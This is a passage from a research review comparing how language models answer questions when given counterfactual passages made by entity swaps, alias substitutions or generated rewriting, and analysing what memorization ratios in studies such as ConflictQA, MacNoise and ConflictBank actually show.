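| Most of the document rewritten | 21.9% |
| Original text largely kept, with extra sentences to justify the new answer | 8.9% |

They found no context mismatches in these documents. But their printed examples suggest that this count covers clashes between names and their surroundings, not facts left over from the original entity. In one example, Michael Thomas Grant replaces the actor Joe Spano, and GPT-4 updated the surname throughout. But Grant still has Spano's date of birth, his roles in *Hill Street Blues* and *NCIS*, and his part in founding the Berkeley Repertory Theatre. Apart from a few invented sentences about Grant's other roles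 and his singing, this is an alias-consistent substitution. Similarly, in the Victoria's Secret example, GPT-4 renamed the founder's wife Gaye Thompson, but the couple still start the company in San Francisco in 1977 after he feels embarrassed buying lingerie in a department store.

In another example, the supposedly false document is mostly true. The question asks when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, last won their division, and the dataset's answer is 1995. GPT-4 rewrote the document to describe the 2020 season, in which the team won 13 games, took its first division title since 1995 and lost to Kansas City in the conference championship. These events all happened, so the rewrite corrected an outdated answer, although the document's title is still "1995 Buffalo Bills season". GPT-4 also kept one sentence from the original about reaching the playoffs for the seventh time in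 eight seasons, which was true in 1995 but not in 2020. A single example doesn't show how common the problem is, but it can arise whenever the language model's training data covers later events than the dataset does. Comparing the new answer with the dataset's would not catch it.

Rewriting is also harder to reproduce than swapping. OpenAI's models changed after Hong and colleagues finished the Natural Questions part of MacNoise, so for the TriviaQA part they added three of the earlier documents to the prompt as examples to keep the quality the same. They concede that MacNoise can still count as synthetic. It remains in use. *ConflictScore* (2026), for example, includes it in a benchmark for detecting contradictory evidence.

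### The coherent version of the Austen passage

The exact swap in the *Pride and Prejudice* example left Austen's surname and pronouns behind, and the alias-consistent version gave Dickens her dates, her home and her sister. A coherent rewriting has to correct all of this:

> *Pride and Prejudice* is a novel by Charles Dickens, published in 1843. Dickens had finished an early version by 1834 and offered it to a London publisher, who turned it down. When the book appeared, he was living in Devonshire Terrace with his wife Catherine and their four children.

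The details now suit Dickens. In 1843 he lived in Devonshire Terrace, in London, with Catherine and four children. The early version has to date from before 1836, when *The Pickwick Papers* began to make him famous, because few publishers would have refused him after that. The passage also leaves out the help Austen had from her father, because Dickens's father, who was arrested for debt in 1834, is unlikely to have approached publishers for him.

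These corrections make more of the passage false:

| Statement | Exact swap | Alias-consistent substitution | Coherent rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | False | False | False |
| Year of publication | True | True | False |
| Early version | True | False | False |
| Who offered it to a publisher | True | False | False |
| Home when the book appeared | True | False | False, though Dickens lived there in 1843 |

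The exact swap changes one fact in the original, but the coherent version changes five, which makes the model's answer harder to explain. A model that still answers Jane Austen may be drawing on what it learned in training about who wrote the novel, or about its publication in 1813. A model that switches to Dickens may be responding to the lack of contradictions in the passage, or to the accurate details about his household.

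Researchers have to trade coherence against minimal change. Swapping an entity keeps the difference between the two passages small but introduces contradictions. Rewriting the passage removes the contradictions but makes the two versions differ in several ways at once.

The amount of rewriting depends on how well the replacement fits the original passage. With Maria Edgeworth, the dates could stay, and so could the father, because Edgeworth's father took a close interest in her books. Only the last sentence would need new facts, such as her home in Edgeworthstown in Ireland. But Edgeworth is also a more believable author of *Pride and Prejudice* than Dickens, so a model might accept the swap for that reason alone. A comparison of methods should therefore use the same replacement in every version.

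*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), which tests models on images as well as text, uses a language model to change one attribute of an entity, such as a person's occupation or citizenship, and leave the others alone. This works well if the attributes are independent, but if a footballer becomes a chemist, the description may still list his clubs, left over from the original.

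Even the most careful rewriting makes a passage coherent only within itself. The title page of the 1814 novel *Mansfield Park* credits the book to the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that has learned this has a reason to doubt the Dickens passage, and editing the passage can't remove that reason.

### Traces that generation can leave

A coherent passage can still have an edit signal, because text written by a language model may be recognisable in other ways. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) measured some likely traces of model writing in Xie and colleagues' ConflictQA dataset. They compared the dataset with snippets of real web pages retrieved as evidence for fact-checked claims. The table combines their results with the lengths that Hong and colleagues report for MacNoise.

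| Possible trace | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Different length | MacNoise documents average 16% longer than swapped ones | Measured |
| Uniform length | Standard deviation of 159 characters in ConflictQA, 406 in web text | Measured |
| Little hedging | Hedge words in 15% of ConflictQA texts, 37% of web texts | Measured |
| Predictable wording | Average perplexity of 7.6 for ConflictQA, 16.1 for web text (Llama 3.1 8B) | Measured |
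| Claim repeated word for word | 5.6% of ConflictQA texts, 4.6% of web texts | Measured, little difference |
| Claim asserted repeatedly in other words | Examples | Conjecture |
| Lost source detail | Examples | Conjecture |
| One uniform style | Examples | Conjecture |

The ConflictQA figures are only a rough guide to generated text. The part of the dataset that Hagström and colleagues used also contains Wikipedia passages, so the generated passages alone may differ more from the web pages than these averages suggest. Subject matter may also explain some of the difference, because evidence about a disputed political claim contains more hedging than a short text about who composed an opera.

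Conflict passages may still be insistent in other ways, even though the figure for word-for-word repetition is low. One passage from Xie and colleagues asserts four times in five sentences that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, beginning with "indeed" and ending with "there is no doubt". The passage about black snow opens with "Contrary to popular belief". Encyclopedia writers have no reason to defend the capital of France like this. Slocum and colleagues counted words of surprise in their synthetic documents, but nobody seems to have done the same for conflict passages.

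Generated text can also lack the specific details that a real source contains. ConflictQA has two texts about a man named George Rankin. The one written by a language model describes a lawyer who belongs to the American Bar Association and is a partner at "one of the top law firms in the country". The Wikipedia text describes an Australian soldier and politician, born in Bamawm, Victoria, as the tenth child of an Irish farmer. A model can also drop such details when it rewrites a source that includes them. GPT-4's version of the Victoria's Secret document keeps the year 1977 but omits the exact date, 12 June, and the reference to *Newsweek*. Counting the names, dates and quantities in each MacNoise document and in its source would show whether such losses are typical.

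Hong and colleagues told the language model to write in a "completely different style than the original document", so the rewritten documents probably differ from their sources in style as well as in their answers. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also consider entity swaps shallow, but they asked for a matching style, including citations of experiments, when they had GPT-5 write evidence that conflicts with findings from research abstracts. They then checked a 30% sample for consistency of style and argument.

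## Direct comparisons of the answers models give

Most studies that count a model's answers use only one kind of conflict passage, so comparing methods usually means comparing different studies. The oldest counts come from entity swaps.

### Same-type swaps in 2021

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a language model from Google, to answer Natural Questions from a single retrieved passage. At test time they gave it the dataset's own passage instead, after swapping the answer for a random one of the same type. The memorization ratio depended heavily on which questions they asked:

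| Test questions | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5% |
| Development questions whose answers also occur in training | 27.1% |
| NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles | 9.3% |
| Development questions whose answers never occur in training | 1.5% |

The same program made all of these passages, and there is no reason for its swaps to be clumsier for familiar answers than for unfamiliar ones. Clumsiness therefore can't explain the drop from 27.1% to 1.5%. The drop more likely happened because fine-tuning had taught the model the familiar answers.

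The model's confidence shows a similar pattern. Longpre and colleagues checked how often the model was more confident in its answer to the original passage than in its answer to the swapped one. When it gave the substituted answer, this happened in 69.9% of cases on training questions but only 52.0% on questions with unfamiliar answers, which is close to chance. If an odd name alone lowered the model's confidence, both figures should be high. Some swaps did lower its confidence regardless of memory, though. When it gave neither the original nor the substituted answer, it was less confident on the swapped passage in more than 80% of cases on both sets.

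The ratio also rose with model size. On training questions and familiar development questions, it went from under 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). Better retrieval during training lowered it. When Longpre and colleagues trained some models on lower-ranked search results, which contain the answer less often, those models reverted to the original answer more often when tested on swaps, presumably because they had learned to answer without relying on the passages.

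### Swapped and generated passages on the same questions

Xie and colleagues compared the two kinds of passage by testing ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM2, Qwen-7B, two sizes of Llama2 and two of Vicuna on the same PopQA questions. Each model saw one passage, either swapped or generated, and answered by multiple choice, with "Uncertain" as an option. The models tended to keep their original answers after seeing swapped passages but mostly switched after seeing generated ones. Xie and colleagues conclude that models are "highly receptive" to evidence as long as it is coherent.

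Llama2-7B was usually confident when it switched to the counterfactual answer. In 91.3% of 1,000 sampled cases where it chose that answer from a generated passage, it gave the answer a probability of at least 95%. (The paper's text attributes this probability to the original answer, which must be a slip, since the model had chosen the other one.) When the models saw two generated passages supporting the counterfactual answer, none of the eight chose "Uncertain" on more than 1.8% of PopQA questions, so the memorization ratio leaves out very few answers there.

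Problems in the data, rather than a model's resistance to new information, explain some of the remaining original answers. Xie and colleagues read 50 of these answers and attributed 34 to ambiguous passages, claims that contradict common sense, or questions that gave the answer away. For example, one generated passage was supposed to make cycling the sport of EuroBasket 1953 but described a basketball tournament that also held a cycling race, so a model that answers "basketball" has followed the passage.

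### Whether coherence explains the difference

In this comparison, the generated passages were more persuasive than the swapped ones. Coherence may not be the reason, because the passages also differed in where their text came from.

Xie and colleagues filtered out unconvincing paragraphs from those the model had written to justify its own answers, then swapped names in the rest. With the name swapped, the Vivaldi paragraph would describe Yasunori Mitsuda as a prolific Italian composer of the Baroque era whose opera opened in Venice in 1714. Almost every detail except the name would still point to Vivaldi, and the model itself chose those details to support its answer. The generated passage about Mitsuda contains none of them.

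A model may keep its answer here because it notices the contradiction and stops trusting the passage, as Xie and colleagues suggest, or it may just weigh the clues, most of which favour Vivaldi. Another of their experiments shows that clues for the original answer can be effective even when each text is coherent by itself. When ChatGPT saw its own paragraph and a generated passage together, in random order, it gave the original answer 42.7% of the time and the counterfactual one 56.7%. The resulting memorization ratio of 43% was well above the level for a generated passage alone.

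The amount of support also matters. In the same two-passage test, Xie and colleagues cut the generated passage down to its bare claim, such as "Yasunori Mitsuda was the composer of Orlando finto pazzo". ChatGPT's counterfactual answers fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. A one-sentence claim is still coherent, so much of the longer passage's effect must have come from its length or its invented details. Cutting ChatGPT's own paragraph down to the bare answer made almost no difference. A bare claim might do better without a competing passage.

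Some swaps in the data probably introduced no incoherence. ChatGPT's paragraph about the capital of the Kingdom of France says that Paris was chosen for its central location and strategic importance, and that it had long been a royal and political centre. If "Néma" replaces "Paris", the paragraph still makes sense to anyone who doesn't know that Néma is in Mauritania. The generated passage for Néma differs mainly in its more insistent wording and its citation of an official government website. Sorting the swapped passages by how many leftover facts they contain would test the explanation. If coherence is what matters, models should follow swaps like this one far more often than swaps like Mitsuda's.

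The swapped and generated passages may also have given different names. When a model's own answer was wrong, as ChatGPT's was on nearly half of PopQA, the generated passage argued for the true answer, which the model may have partly remembered. But the swaps replaced mentions of the true answer, which a paragraph defending a wrong answer would seldom contain. If Xie and colleagues compared only questions where a swap was possible, most of the questions the model got wrong would have dropped out. If they kept those questions, some models saw a false answer in one condition and the true answer in the other.

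The entailment filter may also have raised context reliance on generated passages. For ChatGPT, the increase would be at most 11 percentage points, even if the model would not have followed any of the discarded passages. The effect could be much larger for Vicuna-33B, which lost half of its items to the filter.

The format may have raised the number of original answers in both conditions. The prompt asked models to use the given information "and your knowledge", so it didn't tell them to rely only on the passage. The options also included the original answer, so a model that read about Venice in 1714 could pick Vivaldi's name from the list without having to recall it.

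### Systems that follow swapped passages

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found that training makes a large difference to whether a model resists swapped text. This suggests that swapped text is not generally too incoherent to trust, because if it were, models should resist it however they were trained. They studied Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that reads up to 100 retrieved passages and composes one answer from them. They took questions the system had answered correctly and replaced the answer in every passage with a random name of the same type.

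| Dataset | Passages in training | Passages in test | Original | Counterfactual | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1 | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Natural Questions | 100 | 1 | 1.1% | 71.3% | 27.6% | 1.5% |
| Natural Questions | 100 | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |
| TriviaQA | 1 | 1 | 20.6% | 38.6% | 40.8% | 34.8% |
| TriviaQA | 100 | 1 | 8.6% | 56.2% | 35.2% | 13.3% |
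| TriviaQA | 100 | 100 | 4.9% | 52.6% | 42.5% | 8.5% |

When shown a single swapped passage on Natural Questions, the system trained on 100 passages had a ratio of 1.5%, compared with 14.1% for the system trained on one. The swaps were of the same kind, so the difference comes from training. A single retrieved passage contained the answer to 48.5% of the questions, while at least one of 100 retrieved passages contained it for 88.7%. This matches the effect of retrieval that Longpre and colleagues found earlier.

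Context reliance changed less than one might infer from the ratio. On Natural Questions, it rose only from 61.1% to 64.5% between the systems that used one passage and those that used 100 throughout. With 20 or 50 passages it was about 50%, because nearly half of the answers were stray. The rows also cover slightly different questions, because each row includes only those its system first answered correctly.

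Fusion-in-Decoder may process its passages too superficially to detect a bad swap. It mostly copies answers from them. Before any swaps, only 3.4% of its answers on Natural Questions and 6.2% on TriviaQA appeared in none of its passages. Chen and colleagues also edited the sentences containing the answer so that they no longer supported it, for example by changing "won" to "did not win". On the questions where they could edit every such sentence in the 100 passages, the system still gave the original answer 71% of the time. A system that misses a "not" is unlikely to detect that a composer is in the wrong century. These results are therefore evidence against the idea that models generally rely less on swapped text, but they don't rule out that GPT-4 or another stronger model would.

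### When only some of the passages are swapped

On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item mentioned the answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of these passages, the system gave the original answer 52% of the time and the counterfactual one 25% of the time. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the system uses its memory to break ties.

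However, the two halves were not equally good evidence, because one was untouched text and the other had a new name among facts about the old one. The results suggest that this mattered. Among Natural Questions items with answers that never occurred in training, the memorization ratio was still 61.8%, compared with 70.9% for familiar answers. Yet when every passage was swapped, the ratio for unfamiliar answers was only 0.45%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the memory comes almost entirely from fine-tuning. If so, memory can't explain why the system still favoured the original when the answer was unfamiliar. The swapped passages may have been weaker evidence, although a faint memory from T5's earlier training might also be enough to produce this preference. Making alias swaps in the untouched half would help to distinguish these explanations, since both halves would then contain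 edited text.

The system also relied on only a few passages. When Chen and colleagues swapped the original name in every passage except the one the system attended to most, the system still gave the original answer more often (41%) than the counterfactual one (33%).

### Random names and valid alternatives

A random replacement can be absurd. In one item, the Detroit Lions' opponent on Thanksgiving became "Heartbreak Hotel". Chen and colleagues therefore also used names that would be correct under another reading of the question, from a dataset called AmbigQA, or at another date, from SituatedQA. These are the results with every passage swapped:

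| Questions | Replacement | Original | Counterfactual | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Random | 2.4% | 65.3% | 3.5% |
| AmbigQA | Valid alternative | 5.8% | 63.2% | 8.4% |
| SituatedQA | Random | 4.7% | 39.5% | 10.5% |
| SituatedQA | Valid alternative | 14.5% | 58.2% | 20.0% |

According to the paper's table and appendix, the system gave the original answer more often when the substituted name was a valid alternative. The appendix calls this a "surprising trend", but the main text reports the opposite, that a sensible name was easier to accept, as one would expect. On the SituatedQA questions, the counterfactual answer also became more common, because fewer answers were neither the original nor the counterfactual.

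Chen and colleagues attribute the trend to familiarity, since the system had seen more of these answers in training. This fits SituatedQA, where 94.6% of the answers were familiar, compared with 85.9% in Natural Questions as a whole, but not AmbigQA, where only 78.4% were. They add that among unfamiliar answers, with half of the passages swapped, valid alternatives had lower memorization ratios than random names. For SituatedQA, however, this result comes from three questions.

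The table also compares question sets of different sizes. Its percentages imply 43 SituatedQA questions with random names and 55 with valid alternatives, and about 250 and 448 respectively for AmbigQA. The experiment therefore does not establish whether a more plausible name makes a swapped passage more convincing.

A further experiment suggests that swaps leave a trace even when they have little effect on the answer. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when the system should not answer because its passages disagree. The classifier used the system's internal representation of the passages and the probability of its answer. After training on half-swapped sets, it scored 98.6% on new sets of that kind, but only 13.6% on AmbigQA and 28.6% on SituatedQA, where the conflicting passages were real Wikipedia text. (Half of the test cases called for an answer and half for none, so scores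 this far below 50% suggest that a pair counted only if both decisions were right.) The classifier had evidently learned something specific to the swapped sets, perhaps an edit signal or the way one name contradicts another in otherwise similar passages.

### Generated passages in ConflictBank

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used generated passages on a much larger scale. They altered facts from Wikidata, had Llama-3-70B-Instruct write supporting evidence in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report, and tested 12 models from the Gemma, Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen1.5 series. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly both without a passage and with a true one. Every model had a memorization ratio below 50% when a conflicting passage was the only evidence, and above 50% when a true passage accompanied it.

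Su and colleagues say this agrees with Xie and colleagues, and for generated passages it does. But they tested no swapped passages, and those can also give ratios below 50%, as do all four in the table from Longpre and colleagues and all of those from Chen and colleagues with every passage swapped. Specific values would be more informative. For Llama2-70B, Su and colleagues report 9.45% for misinformation, 7.77% for changes over time and 3.73% for ambiguous names. Their text seems to attribute these figures to the two-passage test, but the figures fit the claims about the two tests only if they come from the one-passage test.

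Only the misinformation items are clearly knowledge conflicts in the sense used here. The passages for changes over time describe the future, such as Elon Musk heading Google in 2035, so they don't contradict what a model has learned about the present. The passages for ambiguous names describe a different person with the same name. When Su and colleagues added the year or a description of the person to the question, the memorization ratio of Llama3-70B with two passages present fell from 67.52% to 8.31%. Apparently, many of the answers that seemed to favor memory over the passages were reasonable answers to unclear questions.

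With two passages, larger models in the same series had lower memorization ratios, the opposite of the 2021 result. In the Llama2 series, the ratio fell by about 5 percentage points from 7 to 13 billion parameters and by another 6 from 13 to 70 billion. The T5 models tested in 2021 had been fine-tuned on questions from the same dataset as the test, and the larger ones may have memorised more of the answers. Su and colleagues didn't train their models on the questions for this test, so greater size may mainly have helped the models use the passages.

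The result of Xie and colleagues may not hold for newer models, since all eight of the models they tested date from 2023 or earlier. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models, including newer ones, but their conflicts are single sentences. A stronger model might detect more leftover facts and so follow swapped passages less often, or it might follow passages more reliably despite their flaws.

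## Experiments that separate coherence from length, plausibility and style

In Xie and colleagues' comparison, the generated passages were more coherent than the swapped ones, but they also contained different details and often stated the false answer more insistently. Other experiments change fewer things at a time, which helps show how much of a passage's effect can come from its length, from repetition, from the choice of replacement name or from editing itself.

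### From a one-line claim to a full passage

Fouilhé and colleagues replaced each one-line conflict, such as "The capital of Poland is London", with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) that elaborates the same claim. The passages come from ParaConflict, a dataset from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). GPT-4o wrote a template, the researchers checked it for correctness and fluency, and a program inserted the names. Because the template was never about the original answer, it shouldn't contain the leftover facts that a swapped encyclopedia passage does.

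Across 2,146 items from six relations, the longer passages raised the share of counterfactual answers in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 percentage points (median 19). The smallest rises are hard to interpret because the GPT-2 models already gave the counterfactual answer to 88–94% of the one-line prompts, which left little room for an increase. Alibaba's Qwen3-Base-8B went from 39% to 97%. With the longer passage, every model reached at least 90% except the smallest Pythia model (82%) and Mistral's three instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models (71–76%).

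Some of the rise probably has little to do with memory. Pythia-160M recalled only 13% of the answers when the prompt contained no conflict, yet it failed to give the counterfactual answer to 29% of the one-line prompts. Many of those failures must have been unrelated to memory, and a longer passage would reduce them simply by keeping the model on topic.

Fouilhé and colleagues compare a short coherent text with a long coherent one, and show that models follow an elaborated claim more often than a bare one. They call the one-line version a "substitution conflict", which makes the comparison sound like one between swapped and coherent passages. But a single line has no surrounding text for the new name to contradict, so it is coherent even though it is false. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether leftover facts make models follow a passage less often. Testing that would require a baseline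 passage of about 120 tokens in which leftover facts contradict the new name.

### Padding with unrelated text

Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether length alone could produce the rise by keeping the one-line claim and inserting a paragraph about plant cells between it and the question. They did this only for world capitals. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of this filler raised the share of counterfactual answers from 29% to 93%. The share also rose in the other Pythia models with at least 1.4 billion parameters, but in other model families it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The table lists the models with the largest reported shifts, next to the same models' results with the coherent passage.

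| Model | One-line claim, six relations | Coherent passage, six relations | Change in points after adding unrelated prose, capitals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 76% | 93% | +63.8 |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning 8B | 67% | 97% | +22.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 80% | 93% | +18.2 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 61% | 95% | +16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 90% | −28.2 |
| Ministral-3 Base 3B | 79% | 97% | −38.8 |

In the models in the last two rows, unrelated text made the claim less effective, while a relevant passage of similar length made it more effective, so length alone probably doesn't explain the coherent passage's advantage. The first row is less informative. Capitals make up only 218 of the 2,146 items in the first two columns, and Pythia-2.8B had far more room to rise on capitals, where it started at 29%, so the row doesn't show that text about plant cells works better than a coherent passage.

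Even in Pythia, total prompt length doesn't seem to be what matters. When Fouilhé and colleagues moved the same filler in front of the claim, so that the claim stood directly before the question, the counterfactual share for Pythia-2.8B fell from 92.5% to 40.7%, although the prompt was as long as before.

A version with negated claims suggests that the filler did not make the claim more convincing. When the prompt stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is *not* London, Pythia-2.8B still favoured the negated answer (London) over the correct one (Warsaw) in 9% of cases without filler and 64% with it. If the filler had made the denial more convincing, the model should have favoured Warsaw more often. Perhaps the filler weakens the effect of what the sentence states about London, but not the effect of mentioning London. If so, some of these models' apparent reliance on context is just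 a tendency to repeat a name.

The topic of the filler also mattered. Fouilhé and colleagues tried Wikipedia text about the false capital's real country (the United Kingdom, in the London example), with the capital's name removed. This raised the counterfactual share, but not significantly more than text about an unrelated country did, whereas a theory of supporting evidence would predict a larger effect from the related text. True statements about the capitals of other countries lowered the share in nearly all sizes of Pythia, possibly because they gave the model a list of competing names.

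### Cutting a passage down or splitting it up

Xie and colleagues instead removed text. When they cut the counterfactual passage to a bare claim but left ChatGPT's own paragraph whole, counterfactual answers fell to 18.8% and original answers rose to 79.9%. Shortening ChatGPT's own paragraph changed little. Their explanation is that the model's weights already contain the supporting details for its own answer, so a reminder is enough, but contain no such details for the false one.

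The cut removed length, detail and restatements of the claim at once. The shortened text also competed with a full rival paragraph, and a short claim is weak mainly when something longer contradicts it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, reused the PopQA answers of Xie and colleagues and gave ChatGPT a single sentence supporting the counterfactual answer, with no competing evidence. ChatGPT gave that answer 94.8% of the time. The two studies differ in prompt, sample and probably model version, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 18.8% and 94.8%.

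In another test, Xie and colleagues kept the facts the same but changed how they were combined. StrategyQA questions require several facts, which the researchers normally merged into one piece of evidence. Here they split the evidence ChatGPT had followed into separate facts and left the opposing evidence whole. ChatGPT switched to the opposing side in 38.2% of cases. This test comes closer than the others to varying coherence while holding content constant, although it varies how facts connect, not whether they contradict each other. Some of the switches may also come from the new arrangement of the prompt. On StrategyQA, moving ChatGPT's own paragraph from first to second, with both texts unchanged, lowered its memorization ratio from 59.5% to 42.2%.

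Adding irrelevant passages did not raise the share of counterfactual answers in this setting. ChatGPT's share on PopQA fell from 56.7% to 49.7% when one irrelevant passage was added to the two opposing ones, and was 48.8% with three. The irrelevant passages had their own answer option, which ChatGPT rarely chose. Llama2-7B chose it more often, 13.1% of the time with three irrelevant passages.

### Repetition, paraphrase and added detail

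A generated passage typically states the false answer and then supports it. For example, the generated passage about Néma that cites a government website calls the town the capital in three of its four sentences. A swapped passage usually contains the new name only as often as the original contained the old one, which may be once. So a difference between the two kinds of passage could come from repetition.

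Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating the one-line claim about a capital twice, with no other text, brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% counterfactual answers. Stating it four or eight times added little. The coherent passages brought the same models to between 82% and 94%, though the two tests used different items and scoring, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Repeating a sentence doesn't make it more coherent, so Pythia's gain from the coherent passages could come largely from restating the claim.

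Li and colleagues compared repetition with other ways of filling the same number of sentences. They started with direct evidence, a single sentence that states the counterfactual answer. They then repeated it, added paraphrases of it, or had ChatGPT write indirect evidence, which also supports the answer but adds details. For a question about how many episodes a television season has, indirect evidence might include the title and date of the first episode. They used an entailment model to check that these details did not also support the original answer. The table shows how often the models chose the counterfactual answer on Natural Questions, where they could also choose the original answer or "Uncertain".

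| Model | One sentence | Same sentence three times | Sentence and two paraphrases | Three sentences with details | Sentence and two with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.8% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 96.9% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 59.9% | 76.1% | 83.3% | 80.9% | 85.5% |
| ChatGPT | 75.2% | 72.8% | 86.8% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4 | 48.0% | 80.9% | 87.3% | 58.6% | 69.7% |
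| Claude 3.5 | 56.4% | 88.2% | 93.1% | 71.3% | 83.9% |

GPT-4 followed a single coherent sentence less than half of the time, even though nothing in the prompt contradicted it. Repeating that sentence raised the figure by 33 points, while three sentences with realistic details raised it by only about 10. At least for GPT-4 on short texts, this weakens the view that models follow generated passages because they are coherent and detailed.

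Among the other models, repetition made no difference to the LLaMA2 ones, which were close to the maximum anyway, and if anything slightly reduced how often ChatGPT gave the counterfactual answer. Li and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing is more effective than adding details. That holds clearly for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, but for LLaMA3.2-3B and ChatGPT, a direct sentence with two sentences of detail worked about as well as paraphrasing. The last two columns also cover slightly fewer questions, because ChatGPT could not always produce acceptable indirect evidence. The missing questions seem to be ones on which models tend to keep their original answers.

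Claude 3.5 shows how the memorization ratio can mislead. After one sentence, it gave the original answer only 2.0% of the time, a ratio of about 3%, but it chose "Uncertain" in 41.6% of cases. Paraphrases reduced the "Uncertain" rate to 6.7%. They reduced "Uncertain" answers more than answers from memory, so a study that reported only the ratio would have missed nearly the whole effect.

To control for length, *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) compared two ways of lengthening contradicting passages. One added an explanation of why the passage disagreed with the model's answer, and the other repeated the passage until it was about as long as the explained version. When the task was to answer from the passage alone, both improved the results, and repetition helped at least as much as explanation.

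The difference is clearer in the error analysis. Models saw one passage for each answer and were supposed to report both answers. With the ordinary contradicting passage, 23.1% of errors consisted of reporting only the answer that contradicted the model's memory. This share was 23.2% with explanations and 48.1% with repetition. Although the models made fewer errors overall after repetition, these shares suggest that at equal length, repetition shifts answers towards a passage more than explanations do.

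### Implausible names

Longpre and colleagues tested very implausible substitutes with type swaps, which replace the answer with one of a different type. When a place name or another piece of text replaced a familiar date or number, their T5 model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. (They plot memorization ratios here, so this percentage probably excludes cases where the model gave some other answer.) The model was more likely to give the substitute when the original answer was a person, place or organisation, especially if the substitute was also a name and not a number. On questions with unfamiliar answers, it seldom gave the original answer, whatever the types.

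It is clear from a date question what type of answer it needs, so the model could reject "St. Ives" without examining the passage. That may be why dates and numbers stand out. The type swaps also broke the grammar of most passages, and human graders found only 16% of them fluent. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of an absurd answer from that of a malformed sentence.

Implausible names sent the model back to its memory, but they also led it to invent answers. Longpre and colleagues classified 40 stray answers for each kind of swap. The model had invented an answer that appeared nowhere in the passage in 6 of the 40 after alias swaps, 19 after same-type swaps and 26 after type swaps, so the share of inventions rose as the new name made less sense. The memorization ratio excludes all stray answers, so it understates how much an implausible swap disturbs a model.

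Popularity swaps are better controlled because the rest of the text, including any leftover facts, stays the same. For each question whose answer was a person, Longpre and colleagues made five versions of the passage, with names from five levels of popularity on Wikipedia. On familiar questions, the more popular the substituted name, the more often the model gave it instead of the original or a stray answer. For unfamiliar answers, popularity was a much weaker predictor.

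Plausibility probably doesn't explain this effect, since John Wayne is no more likely to guard the gates of heaven than a little-known person is. A model has seen a famous name far more often in training and may reproduce it more easily. In either case, the name alone changes context reliance, so a comparison of swapped and rewritten passages can be misleading if the two contain different names.

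### Implausible passages

Sun and colleagues varied the plausibility of the whole passage. They took questions with at least two documented answers and kept those on which a model gave the same answer under several phrasings and rejected the alternative. The plausible contradiction was an existing passage that supported a different answer. For the implausible one, GPT-4o rewrote the passage that supported the model's answer until it was far-fetched. If a model answers that boulders made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to aliens holding a dance party.

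The effect depended on the task. In one task, models had to answer from memory and ignore the passage. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage was a plausible contradiction and 71.8% when it was an implausible one. In a second task, models had to answer from the passage alone, and all six did worse when it contradicted their memory. GPT-5.2's score fell by about 31 points on the implausible passages. Contradictions made little difference when models only had to copy the sentence containing the answer, so they could evidently find the relevant text even in an implausible passage.

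When models were given a passage for each answer and had to report both answers, all six scored 1.8 to 13.2 points higher if the contradicting passage was implausible. Sun and colleagues see this as evidence that greater plausibility does not lead to greater reliance. But the score depends on detecting the disagreement, which is easier when the contradicting passage describes an alien dance party than when it presents a rival geological theory. The result is therefore compatible with models relying more on plausible text.

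The passages also differed in origin as well as plausibility. The plausible ones came from existing datasets, whereas GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones by revising text that supported the original answer. The two sets may therefore differ in style, and the implausible passages may retain traces of the text they came from. One implausible passage, about toothache, tells the reader to avoid clove oil and apply a few drops of motor oil instead. A model that recommends clove oil after reading this could have copied it from the passage.

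### Edits that leave the passage true

Alias swaps show what editing does when there is no conflict. They are a reasonable control for same-type swaps because human graders rated the two about equally fluent. After an alias swap, at least 15% of the T5 model's answers were stray. Two-fifths of these were other forms of the right name, so the edit disrupted about 9% of the answers, or somewhat more. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the stray answers and found that the model had copied an unrelated part of the passage in 11 and invented an answer in 6. Bad aliases, such as "His Airness" for the country of Jordan, caused some of the disruption. Even so, researchers can't attribute all stray answers after an ordinary swap to the conflict.

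The model also returned the original name more often after alias swaps than after same-type swaps. Alias swaps introduce no false claim, since both names are correct, but the model still gave the familiar name instead of the one in the passage. An original answer after a swap therefore doesn't always show that the model detected and rejected a false claim. Sometimes the model may just produce the name it has learned to give.

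### How firmly the model holds its answer

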